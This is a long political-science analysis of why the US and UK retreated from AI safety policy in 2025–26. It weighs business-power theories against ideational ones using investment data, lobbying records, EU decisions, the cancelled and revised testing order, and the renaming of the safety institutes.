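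The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, gives lower estimates. Its *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the combined effect of AI companies' capital spending and the stock boom at more than one percentage point of growth, and calls the import share an open question. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a slide presentation for the same institute, Bivens attributes about 0.4 points to capital spending, which he describes as small compared with the technology boom of the late 1990s. His more aggressive estimate is one point in total, with 0.35 from capital spending and 0.65 from households that spend more because their shares have risen. He estimates that losing the whole point would take the country halfway to a recession.

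So officials had good reason to worry about a collapse in AI spending, and perhaps even more about a fall in AI share prices. But Bivens notes that the contribution from capital spending had risen only very recently. The Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order in July 2024, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, before anyone was claiming that AI supplied half of growth. Such heavy economic dependence on AI can help explain why the administration held to its policy in late 2025. It does not explain well why Trump revoked the order on his first day, unless officials were acting on investment they hoped for.

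On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

### Whether safety rules drive investment away

American officials said repeatedly that regulation would hold AI back. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In January 2026 Sacks told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that he feared "we could lose the AI race" with 1,200 different state laws, according to Fortune (2026). In an order published that June as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited the growth in AI investment to his "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed.

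Company spending does not support that claim well. The table uses the Financial Times' figures for capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and may not be exactly comparable from year to year.

| Year | Capital spending | Increase on the year before | Federal duty on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
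| 2023 | About $151 billion | | Biden ordered it on 30 October |
| 2024 | About $246 billion | 63 percent | In force |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 67 percent | Ended on 20 January |
| 2026 (planned) | About $725 billion | 77 percent | None |

Spending rose by 63 percent in the one full year when the order required companies to report to the government, and by 67 percent in the year after that requirement ended. The order did not stop spending from growing quickly, but it may still have had some effect, because chip prices, demand for AI services and many other things also changed between those years.

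The reporting duty was also very cheap. BIS expected its permanent version to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. Using a guess of $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, or about one dollar for every $246,000 that the four companies invested in 2024. Even a much heavier rule would have a modest effect on growth. If AI adds one percentage point to growth and a rule delays 5 percent of the spending behind it, growth would fall by 0.05 points.

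Opponents of the rules would answer that they feared a government that collected test results would later demand the right to block a release, and that the hours were never the issue. A company planning ten years of data centres has reason to care about that. This makes the expectation more reasonable but nearly impossible to check, because it concerns rules that nobody had written.

The officials also described a different danger from Lindblom's. They said that slower American companies would lose to Chinese ones, and seldom claimed that AI companies would leave the United States. Leaving would be difficult anyway. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists the threat of relocation among the ways AI companies can pressure governments, but it also lists the levers governments hold: access to chips, electricity, cloud resources and export markets. Washington controls most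 of these for American companies.

The government's dependence on AI companies' technology may matter more than its dependence on their investment. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, argue that federal agencies now run many of their core functions on cloud services, data systems and AI models that a few companies own. This dependence gives the companies influence, which they use to win more outsourcing. Unlike Lindblom's investors, these companies can hurt the government without cutting spending, because officials can't easily work without them. The argument fits the administration's wish for close relations with AI developers, but it predicts deregulation less clearly, since an agency that relies on a model has its own reasons to want it tested.

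California and New York passed frontier AI laws while the federal government was retreating from AI safety policy, which is the opposite of what Hacker and Pierson's argument about companies' power to leave implies. Companies can move between states more easily than out of the country, so state governments should have been more reluctant than Washington to regulate. This probably doesn't refute the theory, because such laws can reach any developer who offers a model in the state, so moving the head office achieves little. It does suggest that the threat of leaving gives AI companies much less power over rules for models than over taxes or the location of data centres.

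### What companies spent on influence

The claim that officials acted without being asked is the weakest of the four steps, because companies and investors made many requests. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, a day after the Republican convention adopted its platform, and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. The White House invited comments on its action plan in early 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI's submission proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that volunteered for federal testing.

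cainhillier (2026), in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a Substack essay on money in AI politics, puts federal lobbying by eight of the largest technology companies at $71 million in 2025. The total covers everything they lobbied about, including tax, immigration and antitrust. The essay also reports that Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024, and that 73 percent of its in-house lobbyists had worked on Capitol Hill.

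The $71 million lobbying total is about 0.02 percent of what four of those companies spent on buildings and equipment that year. The comparison suggests why structural theorists think lobbying totals understate business power. But lobbying may be cheap, and a small sum can buy a decisive meeting. The comparison also leaves out election money. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, more than three times the lobbying total. The committees that AI investors set up in 2025 were raising money on a similar scale.

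*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of these methods. Regulatory capture means that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months, reviewed earlier work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies, and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research.

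They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built up in their discussions. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, sampled from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

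The 100 articles contained 249 instances of these mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from the Reuters set, contained none. Influence over public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Forty-nine articles also reported a justification for what the company or government was doing, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in the last, from January to March 2025, which covers the start of the retreat.

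The study shows that the press often reported industry influence around major decisions on AI, and it gives later researchers a common vocabulary. It can't show that influence changed any decision, and Birhane and her co-authors don't claim that it did. The coders first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so the results depended heavily on their later discussions. The choice of articles also had a large effect, as lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

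The coding rules also excluded most structural power, because "economic coercion of government" required an explicit threat from a company. A case in which an official dropped a rule for fear of losing investment would not count. The closest category is "government adopting industry framing", which coders often found alongside arguments about competitiveness. It would fit Sacks's remarks about growth, but it doesn't distinguish an official who adopted a company's argument from one who reached the same view alone.

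### Europe's liability proposal and delayed duties

The theory can be tested on two decisions in Brussels, where Trump and his advisers did not make policy. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company could show otherwise. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

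In the same week, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced at the Paris summit a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that Brussels was cutting rules to encourage investment, and denied that it was yielding to American pressure. If her explanation was true, this was a case of structural power, but she had reason to prefer it to admitting that the EU had given way to Trump. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying.

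The second decision concerned the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Companies originally had to comply by 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In early July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause. That week a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November the Commission proposed one, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were late. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

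The late standards were a real problem, since companies would have had to follow rules whose details did not yet exist. Birhane and colleagues are harsher, arguing that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify. Either way, companies had publicly asked for the delay four months before the Commission proposed it and more than a year before it became law. The theory's claim that officials act without being asked does not hold here, although officials' fear of losing investment may explain why the request succeeded.

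Europe also lacks the dependence on AI companies that makes the argument plausible for the United States, because those companies supply much less of Europe's growth. European officials feared missing an investment boom elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues cite German discussions about withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies, and research on companies that pressure regulators by withholding their services from a market. Lindblom's argument can cover investment that a government only hopes to attract, but this weakens it, since almost any government could claim to depend on business in that sense.

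Culpepper's account explains the new European law better than Lindblom's does. The law postponed the high-risk duties, a matter of deadlines and technical standards that attracts little public interest. It also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, after sexual images made by AI had caused public outrage.

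Personal ties are a rival explanation for one earlier policy change. When France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, was a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, the French company with the most to gain. Birhane and colleagues cite him as an example of the revolving door. His role doesn't prove that he changed French policy, but the government was hardly responding to anonymous market signals.

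### The testing order of May and June 2026

The fullest evidence of how business influenced the Trump administration comes from an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that would have partly reversed the retreat. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited access to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Officials then spent weeks drafting the order, with substantial input from technology companies.

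Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies preferred about 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

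News organisations agree that Sacks called Trump that morning, but they disagree about who else did. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* relays a Washington Post account, based on three people familiar with the matter, that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also called. Musk denied this and wrote that he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call.

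According to the Post, the callers argued that even a voluntary system would slow an industry at the centre of the American economy. Sacks also warned that companies would feel obliged to take part, that reviews might hold up minor updates, and that a future administration could make the system compulsory. White House officials replied that the system did not cover minor updates and that the order would not bind a future president in any case. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

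He signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June, in private. The table sets the two texts side by side.

| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out compulsory licensing | Yes | Yes |
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| How officials identify the models covered | Classified tests led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified tests, with the NSA's director deciding |
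| Commerce Department's part | Consulted through the director of NIST | Consulted through the Commerce Secretary and the director of NIST |

In the signed text, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Many reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public might wait longer.

Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the final text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites an Axios report that credits Sacks with the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing. The leaked draft already contained the framework and the clause, so if he secured them, he did so before the cancelled ceremony. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, credits Sacks with less. In the lobbying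 firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he writes that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

The cancellation is a clear case of instrumental power. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former official whom Trump had appointed to run AI policy, telephoned the president, and the president changed his mind. Sacks still had access to the president and had sat in on briefings about the order earlier that week. Semafor reported that the push worked because people at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff supported it. These connections are enough to explain why his call mattered, without a theory of automatic market punishment.

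Structural power may explain more about the draft itself. After a scare serious enough to involve the heads of the banks, officials proposed only voluntary measures and included a clause to reassure companies that compulsory ones would not follow. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the draft about as modest an intervention as the federal government could write, and conclude that voluntary measures had become the most the administration would accept. If the drafters ruled out stronger measures because they feared harming AI investment, structural power would explain their choice. But they had consulted the companies for weeks, and a president who dislikes regulation would have imposed the same limit, so the draft can't show whether structural power was the cause.

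Publicity seems to have limited what the callers gained. The draft was obscure the day before the ceremony and national news two days later. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. It also cites a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, released the poll, and questions about testing for safety tend to attract agreement, so actual support may be lower. Still, the callers won a shorter window but could not stop the order, roughly as Culpepper would expect once an issue has become public. Pressure from Bessent and the security agencies could have produced the same result.

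### The same power in 2023

A theory that attributes the 2025 retreat to business power must also explain why business lost in 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were already among the largest investors in the world when Biden signed his order, and officials did not want to lose their spending. Business power can't explain the change if it was present both when the government imposed the duty in 2023 and when it removed the duty in 2025.

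The best defence is that structural power varies, as Hacker and Pierson argue. The four companies' capital spending grew by more than 60 percent between 2023 and 2024, and AI became much more important to growth in 2025, so a threat to that investment would have done more damage to Trump than to Biden. This explains the direction of change between 2023 and 2025, but it does not easily explain 2026. Planned spending rose again, to about $725 billion, and Sacks claimed that AI supplied three-quarters of growth, so structural power should have been greater than ever. Yet the government created its first process since the retreat for examining frontier models before release, and in June it limited what Anthropic could do with its own models. Before that, according to Kahn, the White House had stopped the company from giving more organisations access to Mythos.

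Block's exception for wars and depressions could rescue the theory. If Mythos frightened officials as a military threat would, they would have cared less about business confidence for a time. The measures of 2026 offer some support for this, because they came from security and financial officials and concentrated on cyberattacks. But a scare over one model is much less serious than a war, and widening the exception that much would let the theory explain almost any outcome.

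Biden's order was not clearly a defeat for business, because it added only a narrow reporting duty to voluntary commitments that most large developers had already accepted. Hacker and Pierson's warning applies here, since companies may have accepted reporting because they feared something stricter. On this reading, business power limited policy in both years, first by keeping the 2023 rules light and then by helping to remove them in 2025. The theory explains why federal policy stayed within a narrow range better than it explains why policy shifted, and the change of president remains the simpler explanation for the shift.

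### Companies on opposite sides

The companies' disagreements weaken the theory less than they seem to. Lindblom and Block never assumed that executives agree, since each company makes its own investment decisions and the theory concerns whether a rule would reduce total investment. The disagreements do make the signal to officials less clear. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the testing order, while Sacks and, by the Post's account, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it, so an official who wanted to know what the AI industry would tolerate could have found support for either decision.

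Once the order was signed, the division mostly disappeared from public view. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right", and that Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. Their approval suggests that a 30-day voluntary review posed little threat to investment. Some companies may also have preferred it to the compulsory testing that Bannon's group wanted.

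Influence does not seem to have depended on how much a company invests. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each plan to spend more than $100 billion in 2026, but none of the main accounts of the cancelled signing names their executives among the callers. Sacks, who runs no AI company, made the decisive call. Meta is a very large investor, but its influence in 2026 seems to have owed as much to Zuckerberg's personal access. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that he proposed and then drafted the voluntary accord on AI that Trump and six companies signed in September during a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September signing but did not sign.

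## Ideas, and the change from safety to security and opportunity

Theories of business power assume that officials know which rules investors will dislike. This was hard to know in 2025, because the largest developers disagreed about regulation. An official who concluded that safety rules endangered AI investment had to rely on some belief about how regulation affects innovation. Ideational theories focus on such beliefs. They hold that policy depends on how officials define a problem, and that it can change when the definition changes, even if the interests involved stay the same.

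Governments that had talked about AI safety in 2023 were talking about security and opportunity by the middle of 2025. It is less clear whether their goals had changed too, and whether the new ideas caused the change in policy or only justified it.

### Settings, instruments and goals

In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, a study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, Hall (1993) sorts policy changes into three orders by how deep they go. Every policy has goals, instruments for reaching them, and settings for those instruments. If the goal is to ease old people's financial problems, a state pension is an instrument and the size of the payment is its setting. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change also alters the instruments, while the goals stay much the same. A third-order change alters all three, including which goal matters most.

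British chancellors made first-order changes when they adjusted taxes and spending in every budget. The Treasury made a second-order change in 1976, when it began to control departments' spending with cash limits instead of planning it by volume. The third-order change came mainly after Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979. Her government put low inflation ahead of low unemployment, relied more on controlling the money supply than on the budget, and abolished controls on wages, foreign exchange and bank lending.

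Hall calls the ideas behind such a policy a "policy paradigm", a framework that defines officials' goals, the instruments they can use and the kind of problem they face. He took the word "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For most of the period after the Second World War, British officials followed John Maynard Keynes in thinking that the private economy was unstable and that government could reduce unemployment by spending more or taxing less. Monetarists thought the private economy was stable and blamed inflation on growth in the money supply. Because the two sides disagreed about how the economy worked, they could not agree on what evidence would settle the dispute.

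Hall describes how monetarism replaced Keynesianism as the paradigm for British economic policy. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian theory could neither predict nor explain. The Treasury's forecasts went wrong, and ministers tried one wage policy after another. In 1976 the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession. Members of Parliament made the Treasury release its economic model, new research institutes opened, and newspapers took up the debate. Thatcher adopted monetarism while in opposition, although few British economists accepted it. Once in office, she gave its supporters seats on the main cabinet committees and a senior post in the Treasury.

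The best evidence that the paradigm itself mattered comes from comparing Thatcher with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974. Both promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller role for the state, and both met rising unemployment and demands for more spending, but only Heath gave in. Hall argues that this was because Heath had no economic theory to support his programme, whereas Thatcher could answer her critics with monetarism. Thatcher had also seen Heath fail, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the paradigm.

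### Uncertainty and two kinds of talk

The political scientist Mark Blyth gives ideas a larger role. His book *Great Transformations* (2002) examines economic policy in the United States and Sweden during the crises of the 1930s and the 1970s. In *What's Next for the Economy*, a Newswise press release about the book, he argues that the facts of a deep crisis don't point to a single diagnosis. Each diagnosis would benefit different groups, and people who get their diagnosis accepted can "restructure who gets what in the economy".

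Blyth's argument suits AI policy because the uncertainty was so great. In 2023 nobody could measure the chance of a catastrophe or say how much a testing rule would slow a company down. If the main problem was unsafe models, independent testers and regulators deserved more authority. If it was China, defence and intelligence agencies did. If it was slow adoption, government should interfere less with developers. Uncertainty may also explain why companies in the same business took different sides, since a company that can't foresee a rule's effects has to rely on its beliefs to decide whether the rule would hurt it.

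Schmidt (2008), in *Discursive Institutionalism*, makes a distinction that helps to show whether new language is sincere. Officials, experts and interest groups use "coordinative" discourse to work out a policy, and political leaders use "communicative" discourse to present it to the public. The two can differ, as when Tony Blair accepted the idea of a European army in talks with other governments but rejected the label at home after British newspapers attacked it. If only the public language changes, leaders may be describing an old policy in new terms. If officials also change their instructions to one another and to the people they work with, the new idea is probably guiding them.

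Paradigms, policy images and slogans are easy to confuse. A paradigm guides policymakers. A policy image belongs to the wider public, who may find AI frightening without having a view on how to test it. A slogan is a phrase that can go with almost any policy. If officials learned that a new model could help plan cyberattacks, those with a safety paradigm would ask whether the developer had fixed the problem before release. Those concerned mainly with security would want to see the model before an enemy could use it, and those concerned mainly with opportunity would ask how much a rule would delay American companies. None of them could decide what to do from the word "opportunity" alone. Hall allows for a case between a paradigm and a slogan, in which a metaphor such as the "war on drugs" can shape policy without a full theory behind it.

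### Vance's speech in Paris

The French organisers had already named the February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, whereas the first, at Bletchley Park, had been the AI Safety Summit. On 11 February, Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He made four commitments: to keep American AI the world's standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and to protect workers. He also suggested that large companies ask for safety rules in order to hold back smaller competitors. But he said that safety concerns would not all disappear.

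Vance's speech changed nothing by itself on Hall's scale, because it did not create or abolish an instrument. Trump had already set the new goal, American dominance in AI, in his order of 23 January. Vance told foreign governments about it and gave the reasoning. Jake Sullivan, speaking for Biden the previous October, had expected safety standards to speed adoption, while Vance thought they would hinder it. Schmidt would call this a disagreement over "cognitive" ideas, which concern what works, rather than "normative" ideas about what is right. Vance's remarks on censorship and bias were normative, and he and the Biden administration disagreed much more on those subjects.

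The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement but gave different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In the commentary *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, treats the refusal as a sign that Britain was aligning itself with American priorities. The timing supports this, but Britain complained partly that the statement did too little, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's argument.

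### The institutes before and after their new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. He said the institute's work "won't change", and the evidence mostly supports him. Before the renaming, according to Rachovitsa, the institute tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they could manipulate people, how well their safeguards worked and how they affected society. It then stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, and formed a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images.

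But the institute also kept studying AI systems that might escape human control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offered more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Most researchers would consider that work central to AI safety.

Rachovitsa gives a bleaker account, based largely on changes in vocabulary. The institute's public pages replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Rachovitsa concludes that the British and American bodies now deal only with security, meaning protection against malicious people and outside threats. "Only" is too strong for Britain, since a model that resists its own developers is not an outside threat. Rachovitsa's argument that social harms lost their place is more convincing, because an institute that no longer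 studies discrimination won't find much evidence of it.

The American body changed more. In late 2024 US AISI tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, together with its British counterpart, and drafted voluntary guidance on preventing misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and his department has since changed the name again to include "super intelligence". Lutnick kept voluntary testing but limited it to "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told the centre to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models. That September CAISI published a comparison that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Such comparisons served a new goal, persuading the world to choose American AI.

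NIST's March instruction to partner scientists is the best evidence that the change went beyond public language. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members of the institute's research consortium, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Officials wrote it for researchers, not voters, so it was coordinative discourse in Schmidt's terms, and it matched what Vance had said in public. It does not show how much the research itself changed, because a scientist can run the same test on a model as before and call it security instead of safety.

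The leaders of the G7 countries changed much less. Their 2023 code of conduct for developers had promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Their statement on AI and prosperity from the June 2025 summit in Canada left out the word "safety" and dealt mainly with energy and with adoption by business and government. However, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, continued to run the system through which companies report on how they follow the 2023 code. Schmidt observes that vague wording helps in diplomacy because each government can read the same text in its own way. A joint statement needed Trump's agreement, and the other leaders may have given up the word "safety" to get it.

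The table applies Hall's scale to these changes and to the end of the company reports. The classifications are judgements, since Hall designed his scale for a much older and more settled field.

| Change | What stayed | What was new | Deepest level affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech | Existing American instruments | A public ranking of opportunity above safety | None by itself |
| UK AISI's renaming | Tests of dangerous capabilities, research on control | A team on crime; no work on bias or speech | Settings, with one goal dropped |
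| US AISI's renaming | Voluntary agreements and testing | Comparisons with foreign models; resistance to foreign rules | Goals |
| NIST's instruction | The research consortium | Ideological bias in place of safety and fairness | Goals, at least on paper |
| G7 statement | The 2023 code and company reporting | Emphasis on prosperity and adoption | Public language |
| End of company reports | Voluntary testing | No compulsory reports | Instruments |

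The American changes don't fit Hall's scale neatly. In his account, a new goal brings new instruments, as the goal of low inflation brought targets for the money supply. The Trump administration reordered the goals of the testing body but kept its main instrument, voluntary testing, because it could serve security and competition as well as safety. Britain renamed its testing body in a similar way but changed its goals much less.

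Not all other governments followed. According to Rachovitsa, in 2025 the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, and the other members rejected it, although the network later dropped "safety" from its title. The United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead both. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

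### Threats and risks in American documents

The language of security was common in American AI policy long before 2025. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. "Securitisation" means presenting an issue as a danger so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. The paper distinguishes the language of threat, in which speakers name an enemy and demand urgent action, from the language of risk, in which they describe harms that might arise from many causes and call for precautions and continuing management.

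They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. In Biden's 2023 order, "risk" made up 42 percent of all codes and "regulation" 20 percent, while "militarisation" made up less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, "militarisation" made up about 11 percent and "regulation" 3 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

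Their totals also let readers check whether the two languages really differ. The table shows the number of times two codes appeared together, divided by the total for the code in the first column.

| Code | Total uses | Appearances with "regulation" per 100 uses | Appearances with "militarisation" per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 383 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Adversary | 255 | 0.4 | 7.1 |

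Talk of risk accompanied regulation about three times as often as talk of threat did, but "threat" was barely more likely than "risk" to appear with "militarisation". Naming an adversary was the clearest sign of military thinking, so describing AI as a contest with a rival may be the most important change a government can make.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise the possibility that Trump's officials talk about threats and Biden's about risks, but they call the study's evidence inconclusive. In 2020 Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies that mostly used the language of risk. The two most military documents from his first term came from the national security commission, which Congress created, and from the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress. Both were about national security, so they would have discussed armed forces under any president.

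The study also can't show what changed during the retreat, because the documents it names date from 2019 to 2024. It reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. The researchers' organisation, which works on global catastrophic risks, funded the study, and they favour managing AI through ordinary regulation. They argue that the reporting duty in Biden's order needed no exceptional justification, because governments require similar reports from drug and aircraft makers. On that view, officials could have stopped treating AI as an emergency without abandoning safety rules.

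### Whether ideas caused the change

Politicians have to give reasons for what they do, so almost every policy involves ideas. Schmidt describes how researchers try to show that those ideas also affected the outcome, by ruling out other causes and comparing similar cases in which the ideas differed. In her example, Britain and New Zealand adopted comparable free-market reforms, but Thatcher tried to persuade the public while she was making them and New Zealand's finance minister, Roger Douglas, did not. The reforms won lasting acceptance only in Britain. Three kinds of evidence would help show whether ideas affected the retreat from AI safety policy.

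The idea came before the policy, most clearly in the United States, as Trump's 2019 order and the Republican platform show. In July 2024 Vance, then a senator, told a hearing he feared that rules adopted under pressure from large companies would protect those companies. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office and a month before Vance spoke in Paris, so its interest in opportunity did not come from Vance.

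This evidence shows that officials did not invent the ideas afterwards, but it shows little else. Ideas about safety were just as old. Hall also notes that monetarism appealed to Conservatives partly because it gave them new arguments for the cuts in public spending they had long wanted. Republicans likewise disliked federal regulation well before they had a position on frontier models.

There is little evidence that people acted on the idea against their own interests. If rivalry with China had been the administration's main concern, we would expect it to have restricted sales of advanced chips even when that hurt American companies. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In August it allowed the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there for a 25 percent share. Defenders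 of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If rivalry with China can justify both stopping the sales and allowing them, it didn't determine which the administration chose.

The concern with ideological bias is better evidence that ideas mattered. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Simple deference to business would not explain why he put a new condition on companies that he was otherwise freeing from rules. But the order was likely to please his supporters, so it carried little political risk.

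**Governments with similar interests chose differently.** South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada all wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, yet their institutes kept "safety" in their names through 2025. Interests alone therefore did not require Britain's change. Britain may have had more to gain, because its institute worked more closely with the American one and depended on access to American companies' models. The Biden and Trump administrations faced the same Chinese competition and the same companies, but they had different voters, donors and advisers, so they are much less closely matched than Heath and Thatcher.

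Trump's two terms offer a closer comparison. In 2020 he signed an order on trustworthy AI without political difficulty. By 2025 his officials were removing closely related words from research agreements. Trump still wanted American leadership in AI, but Biden's order had since tied safety to civil rights and equity. This suggests that ideas had the most influence on which parts of the old policy seemed to belong to the Democrats. That would explain why work on fairness suffered more than tests for biological weapons, which neither revocable orders nor pressure from investors explains very well. Ideas do not explain the timing, which followed the election.

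### A paradigm in two years

The British policy change that Hall studied took far longer than the American reversal. Keynesian ideas had guided the Treasury for decades, and about ten years passed between the first signs of trouble and the adoption of monetarist routines in 1982. AI safety had been a major concern of the US government for only about two years when Trump took office, so it is reasonable to doubt that a paradigm could form and fail so quickly.

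The safety policy had the main parts of a policy paradigm: a shared belief that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, instruments (testing and reporting), and a setting (the computing threshold). But Hall expects paradigms to be strongest in technical fields where experienced officials have built them into the daily work of government. AI was technical enough, but US AISI was too new to have such routines.

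AI safety policy also did not fail the way Keynesian policy had. No accident or study had discredited model testing, and DeepSeek's release cast doubt only on the computing threshold, which in Hall's terms is the setting of a policy instrument. Hall defines social learning as a deliberate response to experience, and policymakers had very little experience with AI safety policy to learn from.

Later work on Britain suggests that policy can change in ways other than Hall's sequence. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that a failed paradigm may survive in part, and that battles inside government can matter as much as political contests. *Policy networks and policy learning* compares the monetarist shift with changes to Keynesian policy in the early 1960s and suggests that Hall's definition of third-order change may be too narrow. *Of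 Paradigms and Power* follows British governments from John Major to David Cameron and finds that they gradually reinterpreted the free-market paradigm they inherited. Tony Blair expanded the state to improve health and education, while Cameron set out to shrink it.

The same could be true of American AI policy, if the lasting paradigm was the older federal policy of promotion and voluntary standards that Biden's order interrupted. Two years would then not be too short for the ideational account, because no safety paradigm had to form or fail. But the account would also explain less, because a paradigm that both presidents shared can explain why neither went far beyond voluntary measures, but not why Trump replaced Biden's policy.

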